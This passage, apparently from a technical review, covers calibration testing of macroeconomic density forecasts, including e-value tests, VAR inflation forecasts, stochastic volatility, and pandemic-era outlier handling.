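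Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that a year of daily checks at the 5% level will almost certainly produce a false alarm. This is true if each day's test uses only new data. If each test uses all the data to date, the chance of a false alarm is a little under half.

### A bet against calibration

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one if the tested hypothesis is true. It works like the payoff of a bet in which an examiner stakes one unit against the forecaster and gets back $E$ units. If the forecasts are calibrated, the examiner can't expect to make a profit.

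In 2023 Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel published sequential calibration tests that make such bets on the PITs. The PIT $z$ of a calibrated forecast is uniform, so any probability density on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a fair bet: its average over a uniform $z$ is the area under it, which is one. They use the beta density,

$$E = \frac{z^{\alpha-1}(1-z)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where the beta function $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the area equal one. If both parameters are below 1 the density is U-shaped, which is a bet that the bands are too narrow. If both are above 1 it has a hump in the middle, a bet that they are too wide. Unequal parameters tilt it, a bet on bias.

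With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the beta function equals $\pi$ and the payoff is $1/(\pi\sqrt{z(1-z)})$. A PIT of 0.99 gives $1/(3.142 \times 0.0995) = 3.2$, and a PIT of 0.5 gives $1/(3.142 \times 0.5) = 0.64$. The bet makes a profit when the PIT is below 0.114 or above 0.886.

For one-month forecasts, the examiner reinvests the winnings, so the e-values multiply. With PITs of 0.99, 0.50, 0.97 and 0.02, one unit grows to $3.20 \times 0.64 \times 1.87 \times 2.27 = 8.6$. If the forecasts are calibrated, this bet typically loses about 13% a month.

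Nobody knows in advance which way a model will fail, so the test learns the bet from the record:

1. Before the new outcome arrives, fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the past PITs by maximum likelihood.
2. When it arrives, compute its PIT and the value of the fitted density there. This is the month's e-value.
3. Multiply the running product by it.
4. Reject calibration at the 5% level once the product reaches 20, or at the 1% level once it reaches 100.

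The bet stays fair because the examiner fixes the parameters before seeing the outcome. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the chance of the product ever reaching $1/a$ is then at most $a$, however long the monitoring lasts. The examiner can therefore check every month and stop at any time.

Checking calibration after every new forecast means that more forecasts are needed to detect a problem. In the earlier example, where the predictive standard deviations are 20% too small, an examiner who knew the exact distribution of the PITs would typically see the product grow by 6% per independent forecast, reaching 20 after about 52 forecasts and 100 after about 79. The variance test, which allows only one look, reached its 5% critical value at 33 forecasts. An examiner who has to fit the beta density along the way will need more forecasts than one who knows the exact distribution.

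### Forecasts more than one month ahead

Each $h$-month-ahead forecast is issued before the outcomes of the previous $h-1$ forecasts are known, so e-values can't be multiplied from month to month. Arnold and colleagues split the forecasts into $h$ interleaved subsequences. They fit a beta density to each subsequence separately and keep a running product of its e-values. The average of the $h$ products is an e-value at any date fixed in advance.

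The average is not valid under optional stopping. Each product is a fair game for someone who learns nothing between settlements, but the examiner sees inflation every month. If inflation jumps in the year after a 24-month forecast, the examiner can tell the likely outcomes of many open bets and could use them to choose a favorable time to stop. The average is valid again if the examiner, after deciding to stop, waits another $h-1$ months for the open bets to settle, which is 23 months at the 24-month horizon.

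Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, show that an evidence process can become invalid when the stopping rule uses more information than the process does. They simulated independent draws that equal one 30% of the time and zero otherwise, and tested the true hypothesis that the draws were independent and identically distributed. Their evidence process used only a summary of each draw, while their stopping rule used the draws themselves and stopped after five zeros in a row. Over 10,000 runs, the process averaged 1.39 at that point, although a valid one averages at most 1. They propose functions called adjusters, which discount the evidence enough to restore validity, with a logarithmic loss, and they list multi-step forecasts as one use.

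Arnold and colleagues' own correction uses the highest value each product has reached so far. Ville's result holds for each subsequence separately, so the test averages these $h$ maxima and divides by a penalty of $e\log(h)$. To reject at the 1% level, the average must exceed about 675 at 12 months and 864 at 24 months, compared with 100 for one-month forecasts. One subsequence can push the average over the threshold by itself, but at 24 months its maximum would have to reach about 20,700.

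If predictive standard deviations were 20% too small, a typical subsequence would need about 116 forecasts to reach 864, which would take 232 years at the 24-month horizon. A lucky run in one subsequence would shorten the wait, but probably still to many decades. At these horizons, the formal test can detect severe miscalibration but not moderate overconfidence.

A beta density fitted to two or three PITs is unreliable, so Arnold and colleagues recommend setting the first ten e-values to 1, which means placing no bet. A 24-month test has 24 subsequences, so applying this rule to each one means placing no bets for 240 months, and the twenty-year record with 240 forecast origins would end before the first bet.

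Grob and colleagues, who applied these tests to inflation forecasts, describe a warm-up of ten per subsequence only for the version that uses ranks, which they need for just one of their models. For PITs, they mention setting the first ten e-values to 1, and their multi-step formula skips only the first two in each subsequence. For their 12-month euro-area forecasts, betting starts in 2013 if two are skipped per subsequence, but around September 2021 if ten are skipped, which leaves only three or four bets in each subsequence.

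### Inflation in three economies

Grob and colleagues forecast year-on-year consumer price inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. For each economy they used about 20 monthly series covering money and credit, interest rates and prices. They used the first 40% of each sample only for estimation, then re-estimated every model each month on all the data to date. This produced 470 one-month forecasts for the United States (from 1986), 305 for Switzerland (from 2000) and 175 for the euro area (from late 2010), all ending in April 2025.

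The three Bayesian VARs differ only in the prior. One uses a diffuse prior, which does not shrink the coefficients, and the other two use a Minnesota prior and a Normal-Wishart prior. The competing models include a no-change forecast with a normal band, an autoregression in which each monthly change in inflation depends on the previous one, and a dynamic factor model, which condenses the 20 series into a few unobserved common factors.

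The VARs' PIT histograms were mostly U-shaped, so the bands were too narrow. The table gives the results for the Normal-Wishart prior, including the highest value the e-value process reached and the p-value of a full-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test.

| Horizon | Needed at 1% | US e-value | US KS p | Euro-area e-value | Euro-area KS p | Swiss e-value | Swiss KS p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
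| 1 month | 100 | 6 × 10³⁰ | 0.31 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 0.16 | 2 × 10⁴ | 0.97 |
| 3 months | 299 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.07 | 1 × 10⁵¹ | <0.001 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 6 months | 487 | 4 × 10³⁰ | <0.001 | 3 × 10⁷⁹ | <0.001 | 274 | 0.02 |
| 12 months | 675 | 5 × 10³⁶ | <0.001 | 2 × 10⁷⁸ | <0.001 | 4 × 10⁴ | <0.001 |

The average of the maxima is never smaller than the highest average, so every entry above its threshold is a formal rejection. All three priors fail in ten of the twelve combinations of economy and horizon. The exceptions are Switzerland at three months, where the VARs look calibrated, and at six months, where the evidence against them is weaker. At one month the KS test doesn't reject any of the VARs in any economy, partly because it has little power in the tails. Its very small p-values at 12 months overstate the evidence against calibration because they don't account for the overlap between forecasts.

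Most of the evidence of miscalibration comes from short episodes. In the United States, the e-values rose sharply at every horizon during the financial crisis of 2008–2009. In the euro area, there was no such evidence until the inflation surge of 2021–2022. The e-values for the three-month Normal-Wishart forecasts crossed their threshold by mid-2021, well before inflation peaked. In Switzerland, the one-month evidence dates from the financial crisis and the 12-month evidence from the pandemic period.

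### Simpler models

At 12 months the simple models were better calibrated and more accurate in all three economies. RMSE is the root mean squared error, in percentage points. The table omits the e-values for the diffuse prior, which always lie between those of the other two.

| Economy | Model | Highest e-value | KS p | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | VAR, Normal-Wishart | 5 × 10³⁶ | <0.001 | 1.92 | 1.10 |
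| | VAR, Minnesota | 7 × 10³¹ | <0.001 | 1.93 | 1.10 |
| | Autoregression | 6 | 0.24 | 1.87 | 1.01 |
| | No change | 40 | 0.003 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| Euro area | VAR, Normal-Wishart | 2 × 10⁷⁸ | <0.001 | 3.12 | 1.80 |
| | VAR, Minnesota | 3 × 10⁵² | <0.001 | 3.08 | 1.74 |
| | Autoregression | 2 × 10⁵ | 0.05 | 2.39 | 1.25 |
| | No change | 12 | 0.12 | 2.43 | 1.24 |
| Switzerland | VAR, Normal-Wishart | 4 × 10⁴ | <0.001 | 1.31 | 0.78 |
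| | VAR, Minnesota | 4 × 10³ | <0.001 | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| | Autoregression | 2 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| | No change | 2 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.70 |

The CRPS also reflects the narrow bands. For calibrated normal forecasts it is 71% of the mean absolute error, and this ratio approaches 100% as the spread shrinks to zero. At 12 months, the Normal-Wishart VAR's ratio was 80% in the United States, 89% in the euro area and 76% in Switzerland, compared with 74%, 79% and 72% for the autoregression. Bands that are too wide would also raise the ratio, but the VARs' histograms rule that out.

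The no-change and autoregressive forecasts, which Grob and colleagues call surprisingly well calibrated, were better calibrated than the VARs but still failed some tests. One month ahead, the autoregression's e-value reached 18,000 in the United States and 200 in the euro area, and the no-change forecast's e-value exceeded 100 in both. For the 12-month euro-area forecasts, the autoregression's e-value was about 300 times the threshold.

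### Reading the path of the evidence

The product is a record of winnings, and it can fall while the forecasts are bad. The dynamic factor model's one-month US forecasts were too wide in the 1990s, and the product climbed to almost 100,000. In the early 2000s they became too narrow. The fitted density still had its hump, so the examiner was betting on the wrong fault and lost money. By the end of the sample the PIT histogram looked flat, because the two faults had cancelled out. (The paper's text gives the KS p-value for these forecasts as 0.97 and its table gives 0.097, and neither rejects at the 5% level.)

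The rank test can have almost no power in such cases. One benchmark uses the last 20 inflation rates as its predictive distribution. In the euro area, 46% of one-month outcomes took the lowest or highest possible rank, against about 10% expected under calibration, yet the e-value never rose above 1. Inflation stays above its recent range for long periods and then below it for long periods, so the test's bet was probably on the wrong ranks each time inflation switched sides. A low e-value therefore does not show that a forecast is calibrated.

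Farran's PITMonitor detects only changes in calibration. It ranks each new PIT among the earlier ones and tests whether the ranks have stopped being uniform. It would not flag 90% bands that have always covered 75% of outcomes, so it suits a forecaster who already knows about the undercoverage and wants to know if it gets worse. It is much less suitable for 12- and 24-month VAR forecasts. Its guarantee assumes that successive PITs are independent, and overlapping forecasts produce runs of similar PITs that could trigger false alarms. Farran's simulations also had 2,500 observations before each change and 2,500 after, or about two centuries of monthly data on each side.

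### How much the band method explains

Grob and colleagues' shortcut of adding up one-month variances can make bands too narrow. It doesn't explain the VARs' failures at one month, because a one-month forecast requires no summing.

At one month, a more likely cause is that the VARs forecast worse than their fit to past data implied. These VARs predict changes in inflation, so a no-change forecast is the special case in which every coefficient is zero. Least squares, which gives the same coefficient estimates as the diffuse prior, always fits the estimation sample at least as well as that special case, and the band's width depends mainly on this fit. Out of sample, the VARs' one-month errors were about a fifth larger than those of the no-change forecast in all three economies.

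The 12-month comparison is partly between two ways of setting the band's width. The no-change band is based on that model's own past 12-month errors, so it reflects earlier forecast failures, while the VAR band is based on summed variances. The Swiss VARs passed at three months and failed at 12, which would be expected if the summing were at fault. But the factor model's bands also use summed variances, and in Switzerland it passed the e-value test at 12 months, with an RMSE of 1.29 against 1.31 for the Normal-Wishart VAR. In the United States the factor model's 12-month PITs bunched near 0 and 1, and in the euro area its e-value reached 4 × 10²⁵.

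The size of the euro area misses also suggests that the shortcut was not the main cause. Between 9% and 10% of the VARs' 12-month PITs were exactly 0 or 1. A normal distribution never gives those values, but a computer rounds the PIT to 1 when the outcome is more than about 8.3 predictive standard deviations above the centre. Computers can store numbers much closer to 0 than to 1, so these misses were almost certainly above the band. If the summed variances gave 72% of the right width, as with an autocorrelation of 0.3, an outcome 8.3 standard deviations away would still be 6 away after the correction. The e-value calculation leaves out PITs of exactly 0 or 1, so it ignores the VARs' worst errors.

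A few such months also explain why the e-values are so large. Against the Beta(0.5, 0.5) alternative, one outcome eight standard deviations from the centre multiplies the e-value by about 13 million. With the band corrected for an autocorrelation of 0.3, the same outcome multiplies it by about 4,900. An error in the band's width can therefore change an e-value by many orders of magnitude without changing the test's conclusion, and an e-value of 10³⁶ does not mean that the bands were much narrower than those with 10¹⁹. Grob and colleagues report no hit rates, so we cannot tell from their results what share of outcomes a 90% band contained.

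The results also apply to only one kind of Bayesian VAR. The Normal-Wishart prior was deliberately weak, the diffuse prior applied no shrinkage, and the 12-month US RMSEs of all three versions were within 1% of each other. Every VAR had a single lag, although changes in annual inflation can be correlated at a lag of 12 months. A distributional random forest, which averages past outcomes from similar conditions, used the current inflation rate and eleven lags. Its 12-month RMSE was about a third lower than the VARs' in the United States and Switzerland, and neither the e-values nor the KS test showed evidence of miscalibration at that horizon.

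## Changing volatility and extreme observations

Most of the evidence against the VARs that Grob and colleagues tested came from short episodes, mainly the financial crisis of 2008–2009 and the inflation surge of 2021–2022. A standard VAR assumes that the shock covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is constant, but the size of macroeconomic shocks has changed a great deal. US output growth and inflation became much less volatile in the mid-1980s, at the start of the Great Moderation. Volatility rose again around 2008 and jumped in 2020.

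### Averaging calm and turbulent periods

Suppose forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 in calm periods and 2 in turbulent ones, and each kind of period makes up half the record. A model with a constant variance estimates the average variance, $(1 + 4)/2 = 2.5$, or a standard deviation of 1.58. Its 90% band extends $1.645 \times 1.58 = 2.60$ on each side at all times. The correct band would extend 1.645 in calm periods and 3.29 in turbulent ones.

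| Nominal coverage | Calm periods | Turbulent periods | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| 70% | 90% | 59% | 74% |

Over the whole record, the 90% band contains about 90% of outcomes, so it would pass a test of unconditional coverage. But it misses about one outcome in 100 in calm periods and one in five in turbulent ones, so its conditional coverage is wrong. An independence test could detect the resulting clusters of misses in one-month-ahead forecasts, though at 24 months even a calibrated forecast has clustered misses.

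A forecaster usually estimates the model on one period and uses it in the next, so the direction of the coverage error depends on whether calm or turbulence came first. A 90% band estimated on a half-turbulent sample covers 99% of outcomes if a calm decade follows, while one estimated on an entirely calm sample covers only 59% if turbulence follows.

The harm from assuming a constant variance at long horizons also depends on how long calm and turbulent spells last. If each month were equally likely to be calm or turbulent, independently of the others, a 24-month forecast error in a series with permanent shocks would combine about 12 calm and 12 turbulent months, and a constant variance would be nearly right. Spells that last for years don't average out over the horizon.

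### A VAR with stochastic volatility

Stochastic volatility lets the size of the shocks drift. In a common version the shocks of the VAR are

$$\varepsilon_t = M \Lambda_t^{1/2} u_t, \qquad u_t \sim N(0, I),$$

$$\log \lambda_{i,t} = \log \lambda_{i,t-1} + \nu_{i,t}, \qquad \nu_{i,t} \sim N(0, \phi_i).$$

The covariance matrix of the shocks in month $t$ is $\Sigma_t = M\Lambda_t M'$. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda_t$ holds one variance $\lambda_{i,t}$ for each series. $M$ is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal, and its entries below the diagonal make the shocks correlated. Each log variance follows a random walk, and $\phi_i$ sets how fast it moves. Working in logs keeps the variances positive.

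The variances are unobserved, so the forecaster estimates their whole history together with the coefficients. The predictive distribution then averages over future variances as well as parameters. Shang, Wang and Woźniak (2026), in *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions*, write the one-period case as an integral over both. The forecaster simulates a 24-month band as for a constant-variance VAR, except that each path also starts from a posterior draw of $M$, the $\phi_i$ and the latest log variances. Each month, the simulation adds a normal draw with variance $\phi_i$ to each log variance, then draws that month's shocks using the new variances.

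The AR(1) example keeps the slope at 0.95 and ignores uncertainty about the slope and the mean to isolate the effect of volatility on the band. The current shock variance is 1 and $\phi$ is 0.01 a month. If the variance stayed at 1, the 24-month forecast would have a standard deviation of 3.06 and the 90% band would extend 5.04 on each side.

In one draw, the log variance might rise by 0.02 every month. The shock variance then reaches $e^{0.48} = 1.62$ in month 24, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 3.64 given that volatility path. If the log variance instead falls by 0.02 every month, the standard deviation is 2.59. The predictive distribution is a mixture of the normal distributions from all the volatility paths. It has thicker tails than a normal distribution because the wide distributions produce most of the extreme outcomes, while the narrow ones put more probability near the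 centre.

The current variance is uncertain too, because one month's shock carries little information about the variance that produced it. With $\phi = 0.01$, the posterior standard deviation of the latest log variance is roughly 0.37, compared with the 0.49 that 24 months of drift adds. When both sources of uncertainty are included, the band that held volatility fixed covers about 88% of outcomes, and the correct band extends about 5.4 on each side, 7% farther than the fixed-volatility band. The effect is much larger in the far tails, where the probability of an outcome more than 9.2 from the centre (three of the original standard deviations) is about 1.2% instead of 0.27%.

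Using the latest level of volatility brings a larger benefit. If shocks have recently doubled in size, the model's bands soon double in width at every horizon, while a constant-variance band hardly changes. However, with $\phi = 0.01$ and a known starting point, the probability under the model that the standard deviation of the shocks will have doubled after 24 months is only about 0.2%. A two-year band issued in a calm period is therefore still too narrow if turbulence follows.

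The random walk also keeps the central forecast of volatility at today's level indefinitely. Shang and colleagues instead use $h_t = \rho h_{t-1} + \eta_t$ for the log variance, which pulls volatility back towards normal when $\rho$ is below 1. Suppose the standard deviation of the shocks has just doubled, so their variance is four times normal. With $\rho = 0.95$ a month, the central forecast for the variance 24 months later is 1.5 times normal, compared with four times normal under a random walk.

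### Clark's real-time test

In *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (2009; journal version 2011), Clark tested whether the extra equations improve coverage. The paper forecasts US output growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate using quarterly Bayesian VARs with four lags. At each forecast origin from the first quarter of 1985 to the third quarter of 2008, Clark estimated the models on the data as published at the time. Clark compared the growth and inflation forecasts with the second published estimates.

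The main comparison is between one model with and without stochastic volatility. Both versions have a Minnesota prior on the lag coefficients and a prior on the long-run means. The table gives the coverage of 70% bands when the estimation sample always starts in 1961. The two-year figures for growth and inflation refer to the change over the second year.

| Series | 1 quarter, constant | 1 quarter, stochastic | 1 year, constant | 1 year, stochastic | 2 years, constant | 2 years, stochastic |
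|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 88% | 71% | 80% | 70% | 91% | 74% |
| Unemployment | 86% | 71% | 78% | 67% | 80% | 59% |
| Inflation | 84% | 69% | 91% | 85% | 94% | 77% |
| Federal funds rate | 95% | 80% | 83% | 58% | 74% | 57% |

Every constant-variance band in the table was too wide. The estimation sample included the turbulent 1970s, while nearly all the forecasts fell in the Great Moderation. This matches the two-regime example, in which a 70% band estimated on mixed data covers 90% of calm outcomes. The evidence is strong one quarter ahead, where the 95 forecasts do not overlap. The standard error is therefore 4.7 percentage points, and the constant-variance hit rates lie three to five standard errors above 70%. Stochastic volatility removed almost all of the excess coverage for every variable except the funds rate.

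Without stochastic volatility, the variance of the normal scores at the same horizon ranged from 0.21 for the funds rate to 0.64 for inflation, where calibration requires 1. The predictive standard deviation for the funds rate was therefore about 2.2 times what it should have been. With stochastic volatility, the variances were between 0.85 and 1.03.

At two years, stochastic volatility brought coverage for output growth and inflation much closer to 70% but left the unemployment and funds rate bands too narrow (59% and 57%). Combining stochastic volatility with a rolling 20-year estimation window gave better results, with coverage of 73%, 70%, 80% and 63% for the four series in the table's order. These two-year figures are imprecise because only 11 of the 88 forecasts do not overlap, and the standard error based on those 11 alone would be about 14 points. Clark's p-values for the 59% and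 57% figures are both about 0.25.

Rolling windows also help a constant-variance model, because they eventually drop the turbulent years. One-quarter coverage fell from 84% to 74% for inflation but was still 91% for the funds rate. A fixed-length window adapts slowly, and after a long calm stretch it contains no turbulent observations.

Clark's average log scores for all four series together also improved. With rolling estimation they rose by 1.18 at one quarter, 0.35 at one year and 0.64 at two years, but the gains at one and two years were not statistically significant. The two-year log scores of single-series models did not improve, although the coverage of their 70% bands moved closer to 70%, from 86–96% to 63–74%.

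A band's hit rate can be close to nominal even when the forecasts are biased. A constant-variance VAR without the prior on long-run means, estimated on a rolling window, produced two-year funds rate bands that covered 70.5% of outcomes, almost exactly the nominal rate. But 24 of the 26 misses fell below the band, because the forecasts were on average 1.25 percentage points too high. The bands were probably still too wide, as they had been one quarter ahead, where they covered 93% of outcomes. A model's long-run mean matters more as the horizon lengthens, and shifts in means can undo the gains from modelling volatility.

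### Evidence since 2008

Clark's sample ends just before the worst of the financial crisis, so it mainly tests forecasts for calm periods that follow turbulent ones. Clark expected models estimated only on 1985–2008 data to make the opposite error in 2009, producing bands that were too narrow. Grob and colleagues found overconfidence in 2008–2009 and 2021–2022, which fits that expectation because their VARs assume a constant variance, although errors in the central forecasts also contributed to it.

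Later models with stochastic volatility do not consistently produce bands of the right width two years ahead. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues tested a two-lag benchmark model whose coefficients also drift, and its output and inflation bands were too wide eight quarters ahead. One quarter ahead, its 68% bands for output growth, the funds rate and the credit spread covered 67% to 69% of outcomes, and the inflation bands covered 78%. Between the two horizons, the average width of the inflation band nearly doubled, from 0.44 to 0.82 percentage points, while the root mean squared error of the forecasts rose by less than half, from 0.21 to 0.30. The study does not separate the effects of stochastic volatility from those of drifting coefficients.

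Shang and colleagues compare two versions of stochastic volatility in a ten-variable quarterly model of monetary and fiscal policy. The usual version puts an inverse gamma prior on the variance of the volatility changes. This prior gives almost no probability to values near zero, so it largely rules out nearly constant volatility in advance. Their preferred version uses a gamma prior, which allows such values. It gave the best point and density forecasts one quarter and one year ahead, though this does not establish that its coverage is better.

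### What spring 2020 did to the models

US payroll employment fell by about 15% between March and April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous largest monthly decline, and unemployment rose by 10 percentage points. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) used a monthly VAR of US unemployment, employment, consumption and prices. They estimated that shock standard deviations were about 17 times normal in March, 70 times in April and 20 times in May.

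Three such months are enough to ruin a constant-variance estimate. The sample runs for 378 months. If the other 375 have a shock variance of 1 and the coefficients stay the same, the average variance is

$$\frac{375 + 17^2 + 70^2 + 20^2}{378} = 15.8,$$

a standard deviation of about 4. All later bands would be four times too wide for ordinary conditions, and a nominal 90% band would contain practically every ordinary outcome.

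However, the coefficient estimates shift to fit the pandemic months, because least squares weights errors by their squares. Lenza and Primiceri found that treating these months like any others made the estimated prior much looser and the estimated responses to a shock explosive. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of distortion in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, using 16 monthly US series and 12 lags. With data up to April 2020, their constant-variance model's median forecast for payroll growth in May was −136% at an annual rate, and its 68% band widened to 100 percentage points or more by the 12-month horizon.

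Stochastic volatility limited the effect of extreme months on the coefficients, because estimation gives little weight to months with high estimated variance. The median forecast for May was −17.8%. But the random walk in volatility made the bands worse, because at each date the model projected the latest volatility forward over the whole horizon, as if the lockdown level were permanent. The estimated standard deviation of the payroll errors rose from below 10 before the pandemic to a peak near 60 in April, and it was still around 20 in September. In March, April and June 2020, the model's bands were typically even wider than the constant-variance ones.

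### Rescaling the known months

Lenza and Primiceri's remedy uses the fact that everyone knew when the disruption began. They multiply the shocks by a common factor,

$$y_t = c + A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + s_t \varepsilon_t,$$

where $s_t$ is 1 until February 2020 and takes a separately estimated value in each of March, April and May. After May it decays towards 1. The factor $k$ months after May is

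$$s = 1 + (\bar s_2 - 1)\rho^{k},$$

where $\bar s_2$ is the value for May. Dividing the equation by $s_t$ gives an ordinary VAR with constant variance, so the usual formulas apply to the rescaled data. April 2020 gets about $1/4900$ of the weight of a normal month.

Modelling the change in volatility gives nearly the same coefficient estimates as dropping March to May 2020, but different forecast bands. Estimating only on data up to February 2020 implies that shocks will be of normal size from June onwards, and Lenza and Primiceri judged the resulting bands too narrow, especially for consumption. The first version of *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* said that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", while the published abstract (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022) says that it "may" do so. They judged the bands by plausibility because the outcomes were not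 yet known.

How much wider the bands should be depended on $\rho$, and data up to May 2020 contained no information about it. Lenza and Primiceri used a prior with its mode at 0.8, a value at which excess volatility falls by a fifth each month. At that value, a 24-month band issued in May 2020 for a series with permanent shocks is about 5.8 times as wide as one issued under normal volatility. The multiple is 2.8 with $\rho = 0.5$ and 8.8 with $\rho = 0.9$. For a series like the AR(1) with slope 0.95, whose early shocks fade before month 24, the multiple at $\rho = 0.8$ is 3.4. The width of a two-year band at that date was therefore largely a judgement, which later data could revise.

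The common volatility factor is also a rough approximation for inflation. It scales up price shocks as much as the others, although prices moved much less than employment in spring 2020. If employment determines most of the factor's estimated size, the model's inflation bands will be too wide for some time afterwards.

### Allowing for outliers at any date

Carriero and colleagues treat outliers as something that can happen in any month, to any series. Their outlier-augmented model multiplies each series' shock by an extra factor:

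$$\varepsilon_t = M\Lambda_t^{1/2} O_t u_t, \qquad o_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } 1 - p_i,\\ \text{uniform between 2 and 20} & \text{with probability } p_i. \end{cases}$$

The diagonal matrix $O_t$ holds the factors $o_{i,t}$, which are independent from month to month. A large shock can therefore raise $o_{i,t}$ for one month without raising the persistent variance $\lambda_{i,t}$. A second version, which they prefer for forecasting, adds a factor that gives the shocks Student t tails to capture frequent small outliers. Under the prior, large outliers occur on average once every four years in the first version and once every ten years in the second.

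In the preferred version, the standard deviation of the payroll errors rose to about 90 in April 2020, even higher than under ordinary stochastic volatility. But the persistent part, which carries over into later months, peaked at about 12. The resulting bands were much narrower than those from ordinary stochastic volatility, though almost a year later they were still wider than before the pandemic.

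Carriero and colleagues also tried the shortcut of treating any value more than five times the interquartile range from its series' median as missing and letting the model fill in the gap. This removes extreme values from both the estimation and the starting point of the forecast, whereas the outlier model still starts from the extreme value. With this method, the persistent volatility of payrolls peaked at only about 8, and the forecast bands were mostly the narrowest of those compared.

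Those narrow bands don't allow for future outliers. If a series has permanent shocks and a 1% chance of an outlier each month, close to the 1.1% that the first version estimates for payrolls, the probability of at least one outlier in the next 24 months is 21%. A 90% band that assumes none will occur covers only about 82% of outcomes. From March 2020 to February 2021, the missing-data model's total one-month log score was about 950 points below that of ordinary stochastic volatility, while the outlier models scored far above both. Most of the outlier models' advantage came from March to June 2020. Ordinary stochastic volatility had the best score in the calm years from 1985 to 2007.

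Twelve months of pandemic data are too few to compare accuracy at long horizons, so Carriero and colleagues also evaluated forecasts made from 1975 to 2017. The preferred outlier model's CRPS was 2% to 6% lower than the ordinary stochastic volatility model's at 12 months, and up to 15% lower at 24 months. The gains were largest for real income, the series most prone to outliers. The two models had almost the same root mean squared errors, so the improvement came mainly from the spread and shape of the predictive distributions. The CRPS does not show whether the ordinary model's 24-month bands were too wide or too narrow.

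## Shifting means and uncertainty about the model

A model with stochastic volatility lets the size of the shocks change, but the forecaster still takes the rest of the VAR as given, including its variables, its lags and the long-run mean of each series. Mistakes in these choices have little effect on coverage one month ahead, but at 24 months they can lower the coverage of a 90% band by ten percentage points or more. The band doesn't allow for these mistakes because the posterior describes uncertainty only within the chosen model.

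### The pull of the long-run mean

The forecast from a stationary VAR starts at the latest data and moves towards the model's long-run mean as the horizon lengthens. In an AR(1) with slope $\phi$, the weight on the mean after $h$ months is $1-\phi^h$. Suppose inflation follows an AR(1) with slope 0.9 and shocks with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The forecaster knows both numbers but believes the long-run mean is 3% when it is really 2%.

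| Horizon | Weight on the mean | Error in the band's centre | Forecast standard deviation | Coverage of a 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 89% |
| 12 months | 72% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 79% |
| 24 months | 92% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 73% |

Nearly all the misses at 24 months fall below the band.

An error of this size can easily arise if the mean moves. Suppose mean inflation was 4% in the first half of a long sample and 2% in the second. The estimated mean is then about 3%. Inflation stays above this average for years and then below it, which makes it look more persistent, so the least-squares slope is 0.954 instead of 0.9. The standard deviation of the one-month errors barely changes (0.405 instead of 0.400), but the 24-month band is 40% wider than it should be. If the mean stays at 2%, the forecast is about 0.7 percentage points too high, but the band is wide enough to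 cover about 94% of outcomes.

Coverage is much worse when the shift comes after the sample ends. If the mean was 2% throughout the sample and rises to 4% just after the forecast origin, a 24-month band issued when inflation was at 2% covers only 36% of outcomes. As with volatility, a stable sample gives narrower bands than one that contains a shift, so they cover too few outcomes when a shift comes.

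### More data does not correct a wrong model

As data accumulate, the posterior settles on the parameter values that bring the model closest to the process that generated the data, even if no values match that process. Huber, Marcellino and Scheckel (2025) warn in *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* that in that case credible intervals can become too narrow around the wrong value.

For example, suppose monthly changes in inflation have a variance of 1. Noise accounts for 90% of it, and a slow-moving influence that fades by a tenth each month accounts for the other 10%. The forecaster omits this influence and fits a model with one lag of the change. With unlimited data, the estimated slope is 0.09, and the 90% band covers exactly 90% of outcomes one month ahead. The effect of the omitted influence builds up over longer horizons. At 12 months the band covers 83% of outcomes. At 24 months it covers 78%,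 because the error in the forecast level of inflation has a variance of 50.5, while the model implies 28.5.

A longer sample narrows the posterior for the slope, whose standard deviation falls from about 0.065 with 240 months to 0.032 with 960. The band becomes slightly narrower but still does not account for the omitted influence. Ordinary diagnostic checks would probably miss this influence, because the autocorrelations of the changes are 0.09, 0.081, 0.073 and so on, and with 240 months none of them is significantly different from zero.

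### Variables, lags and levels

A model that leaves out a series can still be well calibrated, because a forecaster with less information can issue wider but correct bands. Calibration suffers when a small model with few lags cannot reproduce the effect of the missing series, as in the example above. The 2011 version of *Bayesian VARs* by Carriero and colleagues compared models with 7 and 18 US series. The larger model was generally more accurate with iterated forecasts. With direct forecasts its advantage shrank, and at longer horizons the smaller model was slightly better for many series. Carriero and colleagues suggest that the smaller VAR is misspecified, since misspecification affects direct forecasts less.

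More lags let a model capture effects that accumulate slowly, but they also add coefficient uncertainty, which widens the band. In the same study, 12 lags gave root mean squared errors about 4% lower on average than one lag, with results ranging from a 25% improvement for weekly hours to a 13% loss for the federal funds rate. When Carriero and colleagues chose the lag length by marginal likelihood (the density that the model and its prior give to the whole sample), they got one lag until 1989 and two afterwards, even though 12 lags forecast better on average.

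The choice between levels and growth rates has a larger effect on width. In the AR(1) example with a slope of 0.95 and a shock variance of 1, the 24-month forecast has a variance of 9.38, and the variance never exceeds 10.26 at any horizon. If the forecaster instead models the changes as pure noise, the level is a random walk, and its forecast variance grows by 1 every month, reaching 24 at 24 months. The two bands have the same width at one month, but the random-walk band is 60% wider at 24 months. If the series is really a random walk, the narrower 90% band covers about 70% of outcomes. If the slope is really 0.95 and the series starts at its mean, the wider 90% band covers 99%.

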